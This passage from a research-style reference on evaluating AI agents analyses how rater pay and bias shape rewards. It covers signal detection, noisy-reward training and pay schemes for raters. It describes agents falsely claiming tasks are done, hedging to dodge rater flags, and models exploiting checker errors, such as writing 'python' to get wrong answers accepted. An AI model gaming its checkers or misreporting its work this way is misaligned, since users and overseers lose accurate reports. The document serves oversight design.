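Proponents of the games later reanalysed a much larger set of data, covering 33 experiments and 37,025 participants, in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026; published online October 2025). The paper, which has van der Linden among its five authors, concludes that both games and videos improve discrimination without making people more suspicious in general.

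Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this analysis impressive but notes that all 33 experiments came from the proponents' extended research group. If all the experiments used fake news with unrealistically obvious signs of falsehood, for example, adding more experiments like them would not fix that flaw. Stafford has no evidence of such a flaw, but points out that an independent study by Hoes and colleagues (2024) also found more scepticism without better discrimination.

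The seemingly conflicting results on discrimination may be compatible. Of the 15 effect sizes Seabrooke and colleagues list for groups that played *Bad News*, 14 are above zero, but most are below 0.2. A single experiment with a few hundred people would usually miss an effect that small, while a pooled sample of 37,025 could detect it. Some of these gains could still come from rating the same headlines twice.

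The disagreement over bias is harder to explain. Ten of the 14 effect sizes for bias on the same list are shifts of at least 0.15 towards "false", and one is 1.40. Simchon and colleagues included videos and other games, so their average covers a different mix of programmes.

### Adding feedback or money

Some of the game's proponents have also tried to fix the problem by adding short exercises after the games. In the six experiments reported in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024), players rated headlines and learned whether they had been right and which manipulative technique, if any, each headline used. In the first two experiments, people who did the exercises were better at judging both fake and real news a week later than people who only played the game. In the other four, most of the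 benefit came from recognising real news.

The table gives Seabrooke and colleagues' figures for the change from before to after the game, in standard deviations. Positive numbers in the last column mean more "false" answers.

| Experiment | People in the experiment | Change in discrimination | Shift towards "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden | about 14,200 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
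| Basol and colleagues | 198 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Iyengar and colleagues | 1,002 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Leder and colleagues, fourth experiment, game only | 2,558 (with the next row) | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| Leder and colleagues, fourth experiment, with feedback | 2,558 (with the previous row) | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Leder and colleagues, fifth experiment, with feedback | 419 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Leder and colleagues, sixth experiment, with feedback | 882 | 0.19 | −0.10 |

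Feedback seems to have reduced suspicion more reliably than it improved discrimination. In the last three experiments, the researchers collected the data with and without feedback at different times instead of assigning players at random, so the players themselves may have differed.

*Bad News* mostly shows players how people make fake news, which gives them many more reasons to doubt a headline than to believe one. An exercise that marks players wrong for rejecting real news corrects that imbalance. Raters who only hear about the false claims they missed could become more suspicious in the same way, so their feedback should include true claims that they wrongly flagged.

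*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint, is another meta-analysis, covering 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Its network method can compare programmes that no single experiment tested side by side. Inoculation and media-literacy training made people more willing to call news false but did not improve discrimination, which is consistent with the critics' view of the games. Feedback and information about bias had no significant effect on discrimination or the criterion. Financial incentives improved discrimination and left the criterion unchanged.

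That last result is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a bonus, but its relevance depends on what the incentives rewarded. Unlike a detection bonus, equal pay for every correct verdict gives people no reason to prefer "false". Equal pay did not help Speckmann and Unkelbach's participants, who could not work out facts they had never learned. It might still help people judge news headlines, since they may often know enough to do so but not make the effort.

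### Analysts looking at AI-generated images

Training can work well when the items contain evidence that people can learn to find. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US government analysts. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute talk and then judged 40 more. About half of the images were real photographs. Analysts could zoom in and take as long as they liked.

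The talk covered errors that image generators tend to make, such as malformed hands, impossible shadows and objects that could not work. It used 50 AI-generated images but only 7 real ones, which could easily have taught the analysts to judge too many images fake. However, the real images had flaws with ordinary causes, such as compression, so the analysts learned that a flaw does not prove an image is fake.

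After the talk, d′ was 0.36 higher (p = 0.003) and c was 0.12 lower (not statistically significant). If the analysts' limit had not moved, the rise in d′ alone would have lowered c by 0.18, so the fall in c does not mean that they had become more willing to doubt real photographs.

Kamali and colleagues also report that the improvement came mainly from real photographs, with a gain of 14 percentage points, but their regression results suggest otherwise. Half of the analysts judged image set A before the talk and set B after it, and the other half did the reverse. The table shows the accuracy that the published coefficients imply for each set.

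| Images | Before the talk | After the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, set A | 67% | 71% |
| Real photographs, set B | 61% | 63% |
| AI-generated images, set A | 78% | 87% |
| AI-generated images, set B | 77% | 84% |

The average gain is about 3 points on real photographs and 8 points on AI-generated images. The reported 14 points come from comparing how much the two groups of analysts changed. Both groups attended the talk, so that comparison mostly measures how much the two image sets differ in difficulty. For the same reason, the overall gain in accuracy is probably 5 or 6 points, not the reported 9.

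The corrected figures still show learning, because the analysts caught more fakes without rejecting more real photographs. Every analyst attended the talk, though, so practice may account for some of the gain. The result also differs from that of an earlier course on computer-generated faces, described by Kamali and colleagues, which improved accuracy on fake faces by nearly 20 points but reduced it on real ones by 5.

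The analysts' written comments also became more specific. Before the talk, they tended to write "fingers" or "something looks off". Afterwards, one wrote, "chair seats don't levitate, usually". Another person can check a reason like that, just as they can check a rater's comment that a refund is missing.

### Judging liars and judging agents

The very low d′ in lie detection is a poor predictor of how well raters will do when they can see an agent's records, because a log can settle whether a claim is true in a way that a suspect's manner can't. A cue as weak as a liar's behaviour would add almost nothing to good records, since combining a d′ of 0.20 with an independent d′ of 1.53 gives only 1.54.

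Raters who see only the agent's closing message are closer to the people who judge statements in lie-detection studies, but the comparison is imperfect even for them. Many cues to human deception depend on the speaker knowing the truth, and an agent can make a false claim without anything like that knowledge.

Agents' messages may also contain stronger cues than liars' behaviour does. The untrained lie-catchers' d′ of 0.20 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56. Advani's AI judges did little better, scoring 0.58 when they saw the closing message, but the classifiers that counted words in the same kind of message reached about 0.83. The judges therefore missed useful information in the messages, whereas *Why do lie-catchers fail?* concludes that human lie-catchers mostly lack good information. If human raters miss the same cues as the AI judges, teaching them what to look for could help them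 more than it helps the police, at least until the agents' wording changes.

These studies are less informative about how pay affects suspicion. Training can make people more suspicious by changing how common they think lies are or how doubtful an item looks. Kassin and colleagues eliminated a bias by telling investigators how many confessions were false. A detection bonus also changes how much raters earn by flagging a claim, so correcting their beliefs in the same way would not remove the bonus's effect.

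## How rater bias reaches the agent's own reports

Training rewards an agent for reports that raters accept, so when raters become quicker to flag claims, they also change which reports get rewarded. A simple model, developed for this reference and not yet tested on a real agent, shows how large this effect could be.

### When a claim pays

Suppose an agent has finished working on a task and, given its evidence, the probability that the work succeeded is p. It can claim completion, or it can report failure or doubt. A claim earns a reward of 1 if the rater accepts it and 0 if the rater flags it. A report of failure or doubt earns a fixed reward r between 0 and 1.

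Raters flag a share H of false claims and a share F of true ones, so a claim earns on average

p × (1 − F) + (1 − p) × (1 − H) = (1 − H) + p × (H − F)

As long as H is larger than F, claiming pays when

p ≥ (r − 1 + H) / (H − F)

The right-hand side is the claiming threshold. With perfect raters (H = 1 and F = 0) it equals r, so r is the confidence the developer wants the agent to have before it claims completion. The table shows the threshold when r is 0.6, using the raters from the running example.

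| Raters | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Claiming threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Before the bonus | 60% | 10% | 0.40 |
| After: more suspicion | 80% | 24.4% | 0.72 |
| After: better checking | 80% | 10% | 0.57 |

For example, an agent might have fixed a bug and run some of the tests, with a 65% chance that its work is right. Before the bonus, it earns 0.73 on average by claiming completion and 0.60 by admitting doubt. Once the raters have become more suspicious, claiming completion earns only 0.56. This encourages pessimistic reporting, because the agent now earns more by admitting doubt, even though it would do better by claiming completion if the raters were perfect. The original raters cause the opposite problem, because they make it worthwhile to claim completion even for some work that has probably failed.

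If the agent receives a reward of 0.56 for claims and 0.60 for doubts, training will move it towards doubt, even if the agent never calculates any of this.

An agent may be better off not claiming success, even when it is certain it succeeded. A true claim receives 1 − F, where F is the share of true claims that raters flag, so the reward falls below 0.60 when raters flag more than 40% of them. Rater B, from the start of this reference, flags exactly 40%. Raters who respond fully to the bonus and know that half of the claims are false should flag 58% of true claims, so an agent that always succeeds would receive 0.42 for claiming success. Developers who test raters on a set where half the claims are false should therefore keep those ratings out of training.

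Even a claim that is certainly false earns 1 − H, or 0.40 with the original raters. If r were below 0.40, an agent would earn more by claiming completion even when its own records showed that it had failed.

### How much suspicion is too much

More suspicion isn't always harmful, because the original raters were too trusting. When an agent's chance of success is exactly r, claiming completion and admitting doubt should earn the same average reward. Misses add (1 − r) × (1 − H) to the claim's average reward, and false alarms subtract r × F. If these amounts are equal, the errors cancel and the threshold is r.

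With the original raters, misses add 0.16 and false alarms subtract only 0.06, so the agent over-claims. Suppose the bonus moves these raters only far enough to flag 73% of false claims and 18% of true ones. Their d′ is still 1.53, but both amounts are now about 0.11 and the threshold is back at 0.60. A bonus of the right size would therefore stop the agent from over-claiming, even though the raters would be no better at telling true claims from false ones.

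Something close to this might happen by accident. If raters moved only halfway to their new limit, which the payoff experiments make plausible, the threshold would be 0.56, much closer to 0.60 than under a full response. It would be unwise to count on this, though, because the right amount of suspicion depends on r:

| Reward for admitting failure or doubt (r) | Threshold before the bonus | Threshold after: more suspicion | Threshold after: better checking |
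|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | above 1 | 0.86 |

When r is 0.5, the suspicious raters come closest to the intended threshold. When r is 0.8, the original raters already match it exactly, and the same increase in suspicion means the agent never gains by claiming completion. The better checkers are never more than about 0.07 from the intended threshold. Better discrimination makes the agent's behaviour less sensitive to where raters set their criterion, whereas a change in bias helps only if it offsets an existing error.

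### Setting the agent's caution openly

A developer may want a cautious agent. A customer who is wrongly told that a refund went out may be short of money for weeks, while a customer who is told that the agent isn't sure only has to check. Suppose a false completion claim harms users k times as much as a needless doubt. Claiming is then best for users when p is at least k / (k + 1), so an r of 0.6 suits a k of 1.5. The threshold of 0.72 that the suspicious raters produce would suit a k of about 2.6.

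If false claims really are that costly, the raters' suspicion has produced the right behaviour. But the developer can get the same behaviour by changing r. To give the agent a threshold t, the developer sets

r = (1 − H) + t × (H − F)

With the original raters, an r of 0.70 gives the correct threshold of 0.60, and an r of 0.76 gives 0.72. Neither case needs a bonus. The developer can also see, explain and change r, whereas caution that comes from raters' suspicion shifts whenever the pay, the raters or the base rate changes.

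*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a similar proposal for tests of factual knowledge, recommending that the instructions state how confident a model must be before it answers. Most such tests reward bluffing because they give no credit for admitting ignorance. One model can be the best at every level of caution if the required confidence is stated, but otherwise a model that suits one level will do worse at another. An agent's instructions could likewise specify how sure it should be before it reports a task as done.

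The simple model leaves out that raising r weakens the agent's incentive to do the work, since an agent could collect r by doing nothing and reporting failure. With the original raters and an r of 0.70, an agent that works hard and has a 65% chance of success earns 0.73 by claiming success, only 0.03 more than if it had done nothing. The developer would need to reward successful work separately, for instance by checking the final state on some tasks.

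### What studies of noisy rewards add

Researchers who train models on programming and mathematics have studied a similar problem. They usually use automatic checkers instead of human raters, but the checkers also accept some wrong work and reject some correct work.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how such errors affect GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO makes a group of attempts at the same task and gives each a reward. It subtracts the group's average reward, divides by the standard deviation, and then makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. For a large group, the average gap between right and wrong attempts after this step is

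(H − F) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

H is the share of wrong attempts that the checker rejects and F is the share of right ones it rejects, so H − F is Youden's J. With training, the model gets better at the task if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. In this analysis, when J is positive, the checker's errors slow learning but don't change the final result.

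By this measure the more suspicious raters are slightly better, with a J of 0.56 compared with 0.50 before the bonus. This is compatible with the claiming threshold because the two results concern different choices. Rad and colleagues consider attempts that all go through the same checker. If that checker accepts everything slightly more often, every reward rises, and subtracting the group's average removes the increase. But a report of failure earns r however often the checker accepts claims, so the general level of acceptance affects the choice between claiming and admitting doubt. Suspicious raters could therefore help an agent learn to do its tasks while discouraging it from reporting that it has done them.

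Rad and colleagues tested their analysis by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems and corrupting the checker's verdicts at random. They ran the training five times under each condition, with two passes through the problems per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate test problems on its first attempt. The table restates the results in the terms used for raters.

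| Wrong programs rejected (H) | Right programs rejected (F) | H − F | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 40% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The second row has the same rates as the careful checkers in the running example. In the two rows where H − F is 0.3, one checker is very suspicious and the other very trusting, and the model learned slightly more from the suspicious one. Rad and colleagues conclude that accepting incorrect work tends to do more damage than rejecting correct work.

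That conclusion rests on a gap of 1.4 percentage points in one small model, after brief training on one kind of task. Rad and colleagues also say the gap supports their theory, but the long-run learning rates they cite favour a checker that never rejects correct programs, and that checker did worse.

Their formula for the gap between right and wrong attempts fits the result better. By this formula, when only 13% of attempts are right, the suspicious checker's learning signal is about 2.3 times as strong as the trusting checker's, because the trusting checker rewards so many wrong programs that the right ones hardly stand out. When 90% of attempts are right, the trusting checker's signal is about 2.6 times as strong. These figures come from the formula, which assumes large groups, whereas the experiment used groups of eight. If they hold, false alarms do more damage as agents improve, and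 suspicious raters do the most harm to agents that already succeed at most of their tasks.

The experiment can't show pessimistic reporting, because the model always submitted a program and had no option of admitting doubt.

#### Errors that an agent can learn to use

The corrupted verdicts in that experiment were random, so the model could do nothing to attract favourable errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that whether a model can trigger errors matters more than how often they occur. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can trigger at will may stop or reverse it.

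In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model trained with it solved 0.6% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 85.6% after training with a sound checker. When the trigger was instead opening with "Certainly", the model levelled off at 64.3%. It did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

Models also learn to avoid wrongful rejection. In the same set of experiments, a checker rejected correct answers written in English, and the model began to answer in Chinese. An agent whose raters distrust a certain kind of true claim could similarly learn to avoid making it. It might write "the changes should work, but please verify" instead of "all tests pass", even after running every test. The hedged version gives raters less to flag, but it doesn't tell users that the tests passed.

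Human raters' errors are rarely random, since confident wording, length and unfamiliar tasks probably all influence their judgments. The more reassuring results on noisy rewards are therefore hard to apply to human raters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the model Qwen3 8B on 374 programming problems. When they reversed all the verdicts in 20% of the groups, average performance stayed within one percentage point of that from training on correct verdicts, although the data are compatible with a loss of 2.9 points. Reversing a whole group's verdicts leaves the comparisons inside the other groups intact.

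In another test, Plesner and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 10% of individual attempts, which more closely resembles a rater misjudging individual reports. The model's best score was 0.864, compared with 0.900 for correct verdicts, though the lower figure is based on only two training runs. They also tried unequal rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection, but they say their design can't isolate which kind of error does more harm.

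All of this evidence is also only indirectly related to agents' reports. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained agents with a faulty checker of agents' work.

### Correcting rewards for known errors

If the developer knows H and F, the rewards can be corrected before training. Instead of giving a claim 1 or 0, the developer gives it

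corrected reward = (accepted − (1 − H)) / (H − F)

where "accepted" is 1 if the rater accepted the claim and 0 if the rater flagged it. Averaged over the rater's errors, a true claim now earns exactly 1 and a false one exactly 0. A claim with probability p of being true therefore earns p on average, and the claiming threshold returns to r, or 0.60 in the example. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive this correction for automatic checkers.

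With the original raters, an accepted claim earns 1.2 and a flagged claim −0.8. With the suspicious raters, the rewards are 1.44 and −0.36. A flag from the suspicious raters carries a smaller penalty because it is weaker evidence that the claim was false.

The correction makes the average reward right, but individual rewards vary more. It divides by H − F, so with the original raters it multiplies the variance of the rewards by four. For a claim that is 60% likely to be true, the raters' errors contribute a variance of 0.60 with the original raters, 0.57 with the suspicious ones and 0.24 with the better checkers. Once the developer corrects the rewards, the extra suspicion barely reduces this variance. Better checking cuts it by more than half, so training needs fewer ratings to learn the same thing.

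The developer can also leave the rewards for claims at 1 and 0 and change r instead, using the formula given earlier. This raises r from 0.60 to 0.70 with the original raters and lowers it to about 0.53 with the suspicious ones. Both methods give the same threshold, because the two sets of rewards differ only by an added constant and a scale factor. Cai and colleagues note that if every reward in a group is 1 or 0, GRPO cancels the correction completely when it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. If some attempts in the group admit failure and earn an unchanged r, the correction still has an effect, because it changes the rewards for claims relative to the reward for admissions.

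Cai and colleagues offer a second method that needs only F. An accepted attempt gets a weight of F and a rejected one a weight of F − 1. The average weight is then 0 for right attempts and −(H − F) for wrong ones, so training pushes in the correct direction without dividing by a small number. This works when the model can only be right or wrong. An admission of failure would need a weight of (r − 1) × (H − F) to be on the same scale, which again requires H.

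#### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that H and F are the same for every claim. If they vary between raters, the average is still right when claims go to raters at random, but not when certain raters always judge certain tasks. Suppose a trusting rater catches 30% of false claims and flags 2% of true ones, a suspicious rater catches 95% and flags 54%, and the developer corrects both raters' judgments using their average rates. If the trusting rater judges all the airline tasks and the suspicious rater judges all the coding tasks, the agent does best by claiming completion on every airline task and on no coding task, whatever its evidence.

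Variation with wording is worse because the agent chooses its words. Suppose the original raters catch 60% of false claims overall but only 40% of confidently worded ones. After the correction, an agent that always writes confidently has a claiming threshold of 0.33 instead of 0.60. Training would push the agent toward this wording for the same reason that Egashira and colleagues' model learned to write "python".

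The correction can still help when error rates vary moderately. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a checker that rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% of those in unusual formats, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. The model's average score on six mathematics tests was 20.3% before training, 17.6% after training on the raw verdicts and 31.2% after training with the correction. With the method that needs only F, it was 31.9%.

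However, Gupta and Joshi report that this second method failed in another study, even with the true error rates, when the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes. Completion claims may be closer to that case, because if an agent and a rater rely on the same weak tests, the rater will tend to accept the false claims that the agent's evidence supports.

The developer must also estimate H and F well. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the correction still worked when they assumed too few errors but got worse when they assumed too many, because they then underestimated H − F and the correction magnified the noise. The developer also needs to update the rates during training, since the agent's false claims may become harder to spot.

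### How to detect pessimistic reporting

Ratings alone won't reveal pessimistic reporting. Raters judge completion claims, and a pessimistic agent makes fewer of them. The developer needs to know which runs really succeeded, using the methods described for building a test set, and then calculate two rates:

- the admission rate on failed runs, which is the share of failed runs where the agent reports failure or doubt
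- the admission rate on successful runs, which is the share of successful runs where it does the same

When an agent judges its own work, its hit rate is the share of its failures that it admits, and its false-alarm rate is the share of its successes that it doubts. An agent that has become better informed will admit more of its failures without doubting more of its successes. If both rates rise together, the agent has probably only become more cautious.

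Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs. Based on its evidence, 400 of them have a 95% chance of success, 200 have a 65% chance, 200 have a 50% chance and 200 have a 20% chance. If these chances are accurate, 650 runs succeed. The table shows what the developer would see at three claiming thresholds.

| Claiming threshold | Admission rate on failed runs | Admission rate on successful runs | Completion claims that are false |
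|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (original raters) | 46% | 6% | 24% |
| 0.60 (perfect raters) | 74% | 22% | 15% |
| 0.72 (suspicious raters) | 94% | 42% | 5% |

A developer who tracked only the last column would see steady improvement, even as the agent came to report two in five of its successes as failures.

The falling share of false claims would also affect the raters. If they noticed that only 5% of claims were now false, their best strategy under the bonus would be to catch about 43% of false claims and flag about 4% of true ones. The claiming threshold would then drop below 0.10, and over-claiming would return. Real raters adjust too little and too slowly to follow this strategy exactly, and a reward model keeps the old standard until the developer retrains it. Still, a bonus that produces the right threshold at first may not keep producing it.

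Some doubt about successful work is justified. In the example, an agent trained by perfect raters doubts 22% of its successes because it cannot know that those runs succeeded. Pessimistic reporting means expressing more doubt than the evidence warrants, so a developer has to consider the evidence to identify it.

One way to do this is to sort the runs where the agent expressed doubt by what its log contains, such as whether all the tests passed. If the intended threshold is 0.60, no large group of doubted runs should have a success rate above 60%. In the bottom row of the table, the runs with a 65% chance of success exceed that limit. The overall average would not reveal the problem, because only 45% of all the doubted runs succeeded.

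A second way is to compare the agent on the same tasks before and after a change in the raters' pay. If its success rate and its checking stay the same but its admission rate on successful runs doubles, the new rewards are the likely cause. With 100 successful runs in each condition, a rise from 22% to 42% would be about three times its standard error.

The developer needs a fixed rule for what counts as doubt, since agents can hedge without saying outright that they are unsure. "The refund has been issued; let me know if you need anything else" is a plain claim. "The refund should have been issued" expresses doubt, and an agent that has seen the payment service's confirmation has no reason to write it.

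### Evidence from agents

Studies of agents' reports mostly look for over-claiming and seldom publish admission rates for both incomplete and complete work. Smyth and colleagues counted admissions only among the 774 reviews where the agent had left files unopened. To look for under-claiming, they would also have to count how many reports on the other 366 reviews, where the agent opened every file, wrongly said the review was incomplete. Some reports that said this would be right, because an agent can open a file without reading all of it.

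The totals in *CURA* allow a rough calculation of both rates. The weaker of its two agents, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 113 of 361 computer tasks. It claimed completion 214 times, 96 of them correctly, and declared failure 142 times. That leaves 17 successful runs in which it did not claim completion. It neither claimed completion nor declared failure in only 5 runs overall, so it must have declared failure in at least 12 of those 17.

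If so, it admitted failure in 11 to 15% of successful runs and about 50% of failed ones. The admissions in successful runs may not be unduly pessimistic, since declaring failure can be the right answer to an impossible task. The stronger agent never declared failure, although it failed 71 tasks.

The closest evidence on doubts about real successes comes from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked other agents built on the same models to estimate the chance that each attempt would succeed or had succeeded. These agents were far more likely to trust a failed attempt than to doubt a successful one. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were at least 70%, while 11% of the estimates for successful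 attempts were below 30%.

Agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 were an exception when they reviewed attempts still in progress. Their average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter point, while the true success rate was 27%. Their estimates also fell further for attempts that went on to succeed (46 points) than for those that failed (38 points). This pessimism about successful work was unwarranted, but it appeared in reviews of unfinished attempts, not in an agent's own closing report.

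Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agent to look for bugs in a finished piece of code before giving its estimate, instead of asking it whether the code was correct. The table shows how far the average estimate fell and how well the reviewers told good code from bad (AUC).

| Reviewer | Fall for code that worked | Fall for code that failed | AUC, ordinary review | AUC, told to find bugs |
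|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

When told to find bugs, the GPT reviewer became more suspicious of all code but no better at telling good code from bad. The other two reviewers may have found real evidence, since their doubts increased more for code that failed, but neither difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.18 and 0.09). For GPT, applying a simple statistical rescaling to its ordinary estimates made them much more accurate on average than the instruction did. A developer who only wants more caution from that model would do better to rescale its estimates than to tell it to find bugs, much as changing r is a more direct remedy than paying raters to flag more claims.

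These reviewers received a different instruction, not different training. Evidence on pessimistic reporting would have to come from agents trained to be more honest about their failures, and would have to include how often they report failure on successful runs as well as failed ones. A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no such measurement for agents' completion claims. The same effect might also appear in OpenAI's confession training, which teaches a model to write a separate account of where its answer fell short. It would show up as false positives, meaning confessions to faults that the answer did not have.

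## Choosing a pay scheme and testing it on raters

Before spending money on a pay scheme, a developer can work out what it encourages from what raters gain or lose with each verdict. The comparison below uses the payments from the running example: 11 cents for accepting a true claim, 20 cents for flagging a false one, and a detection bonus of 29 cents.

### What five schemes pay for

| Scheme | What earns a rater the most | Suspicion above which flagging pays |
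|---|---|---|
| Flat pay per claim | Answering quickly | None, since both verdicts pay the same |
| Detection bonus | Flagging on weaker evidence | 18% |
| Bonus, with a 16-cent charge for each false alarm | Being right about claims of both kinds | 35% |
| Bonus only for flags that cite the contradicting log line or file | Finding that line or file | 35% for a flag without a citation |
| Scoring rule on stated probabilities | Stating an honest probability | The developer chooses later |

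Flat pay is common in research. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviews incentives in 88 papers on human-AI decision-making. Of these, 41 mention only base pay, and the other 47 also mention a bonus. Flat pay gives raters no financial reason to favor either verdict, or to open a log. If the developer pays per claim, careful raters earn less per hour than careless ones.

Adding a charge for false alarms can cancel the bonus's effect on how readily raters flag claims. The bonus raises the stake on false claims from 20 cents to 49, and a 16-cent charge raises the stake on true claims from 11 cents to 27. Both stakes are then about two and a half times as large, so the ratio between them is unchanged and the rater should still flag a claim only when the probability that it is false is above 35%, but checking is worth two and a half times as much.

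A stricter scheme would pay the bonus only for cited evidence. A correct flag would still earn 20 cents without a citation, but the extra 29 cents would require one. Raters who flag a claim on doubt alone would then earn no more than before. The table shows how much a conclusive check is worth to a rater, assuming the check always finds the evidence when the claim is false.

| Suspicion before checking | No bonus | Detection bonus | Bonus and charge | Bonus for cited evidence |
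|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 cents | 4.9 cents | 4.9 cents | 4.9 cents |
| 25% | 5.0 cents | 8.3 cents | 12.3 cents | 12.3 cents |
| 50% | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 13.5 cents | 20.0 cents |
| 80% | 2.2 cents | 2.2 cents | 5.4 cents | 25.4 cents |

A 20-second check costs a rater 8.3 cents of working time. Under the plain bonus, it is worth making only when a claim is between 17% and 24% likely to be false. With the charge, the range is 17% to 69%. With the citation rule, the check is worth making whenever the likelihood is above 17%, because a rater who is sure that a claim is false still has to find the proof.

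The citation rule also works on ordinary claims, where nobody knows the answer in advance. A second person can check one cited line much faster than they can judge the whole run. The charge works only on claims whose truth the developer already knows, usually planted test items.

The rule needs careful wording, because some false claims leave no direct evidence to cite. A refund that never happened has no log line, so a rater should be able to cite a search that found no record of it. The evidence must also concern the right version of the work. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported a fix as "already on that PR", though the pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. The agent's push did succeed, but citing it would not have shown whether the merged pull request included the fix. Even a well-worded rule will lead raters to focus on claims that are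 easy to disprove, such as a wrong file count, over harder ones, such as an unsupported explanation of why a bug occurred.

### Paying for honest probabilities

Instead of asking for a verdict, the developer can ask how likely a claim is to be false and pay according to how close the answer was. A scoring rule is "proper" if a rater earns the most on average by stating their real belief. The best-known example is the quadratic rule:

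payment = 50 cents × [1 − (outcome − stated probability)²]

The outcome is 1 if the claim is false and 0 if it is true. Suppose a rater believes a claim is 30% likely to be false.

| Stated probability | Payment if the claim is false | Payment if the claim is true | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 cents | 50 cents | 35.0 cents |
| 10% | 9.5 cents | 49.5 cents | 37.5 cents |
| 30% | 25.5 cents | 45.5 cents | 39.5 cents |
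| 50% | 37.5 cents | 37.5 cents | 37.5 cents |
| 100% | 50 cents | 0 cents | 15.0 cents |

Honesty wins here, and the algebra shows that it always does. If the rater's real belief is q and the stated probability is p, the average squared error is

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The rater can't change the first term by misreporting. The second is zero only when p equals q.

The rule contains no threshold for flagging, so the developer can choose one after the ratings are in. If raters in the running example stated accurate probabilities, and 20% of claims were false, the same set of answers would give all of these results:

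| Developer flags claims rated above | False claims flagged | True claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 45% | about 5% |
| 35% | 60% | 10% |
| 18% | 80% | 24% |

If a developer later decides that accepting a false claim does more harm, they can move from the first row to the third without paying for new ratings or making any rater more suspicious. They can also plot the ROC curve from the same answers.

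The quadratic rule barely penalizes small exaggerations. Overstating by 5 percentage points loses a rater 0.125 cents on average, and overstating by 20 points loses 2 cents. A rater who dislikes risk can answer 50% every time and collect 37.5 cents whatever the truth is. The payments are also large, but the developer can subtract a fixed amount from each without changing which answer earns the most. If that amount is 30 cents, a rater who is certain and wrong loses 30 cents.

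The scoring rule should replace the detection bonus, because a bonus can distort the probabilities. In *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments* (Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues, 2020), people judged whether striped patterns tilted left or right and reported how confident they were. In some sessions one answer paid more than the other. That should have changed people's answers but not their confidence, since a reward isn't evidence of which way a pattern tilts. No participant consistently behaved this way. One group let the payments shift their confidence along with their answers, and the other ignored both the payments and how common each tilt was. The experiment didn't pay for accurate confidence, so it doesn't show how participants would have behaved under a scoring rule.

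Confidence ratings that don't affect pay can also be nearly useless. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who handed over code with a hidden defect had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. A scoring rule would lower raters' pay for such overconfidence, and feedback on their scores might correct it, but neither would show them where the defect is.

### Experiments on paying people to check AI output

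A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that varied what people earned for checking AI output and reported both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. The closest experiment measured only accuracy.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people used the web to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. The results below come from the 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was least sure about. All participants received hourly pay. Some could also earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right.

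| What the person could consult, besides the web | Accuracy without the bonus | Accuracy with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| The AI fact-checker's search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 72.4% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the bonus made people slower. The bonus seems to have helped unassisted people on sentences that the AI fact-checker got wrong, where their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. That result only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and it is one of many comparisons. It also doesn't give a hit rate or a false-alarm rate, because these sentences include both true and false ones.

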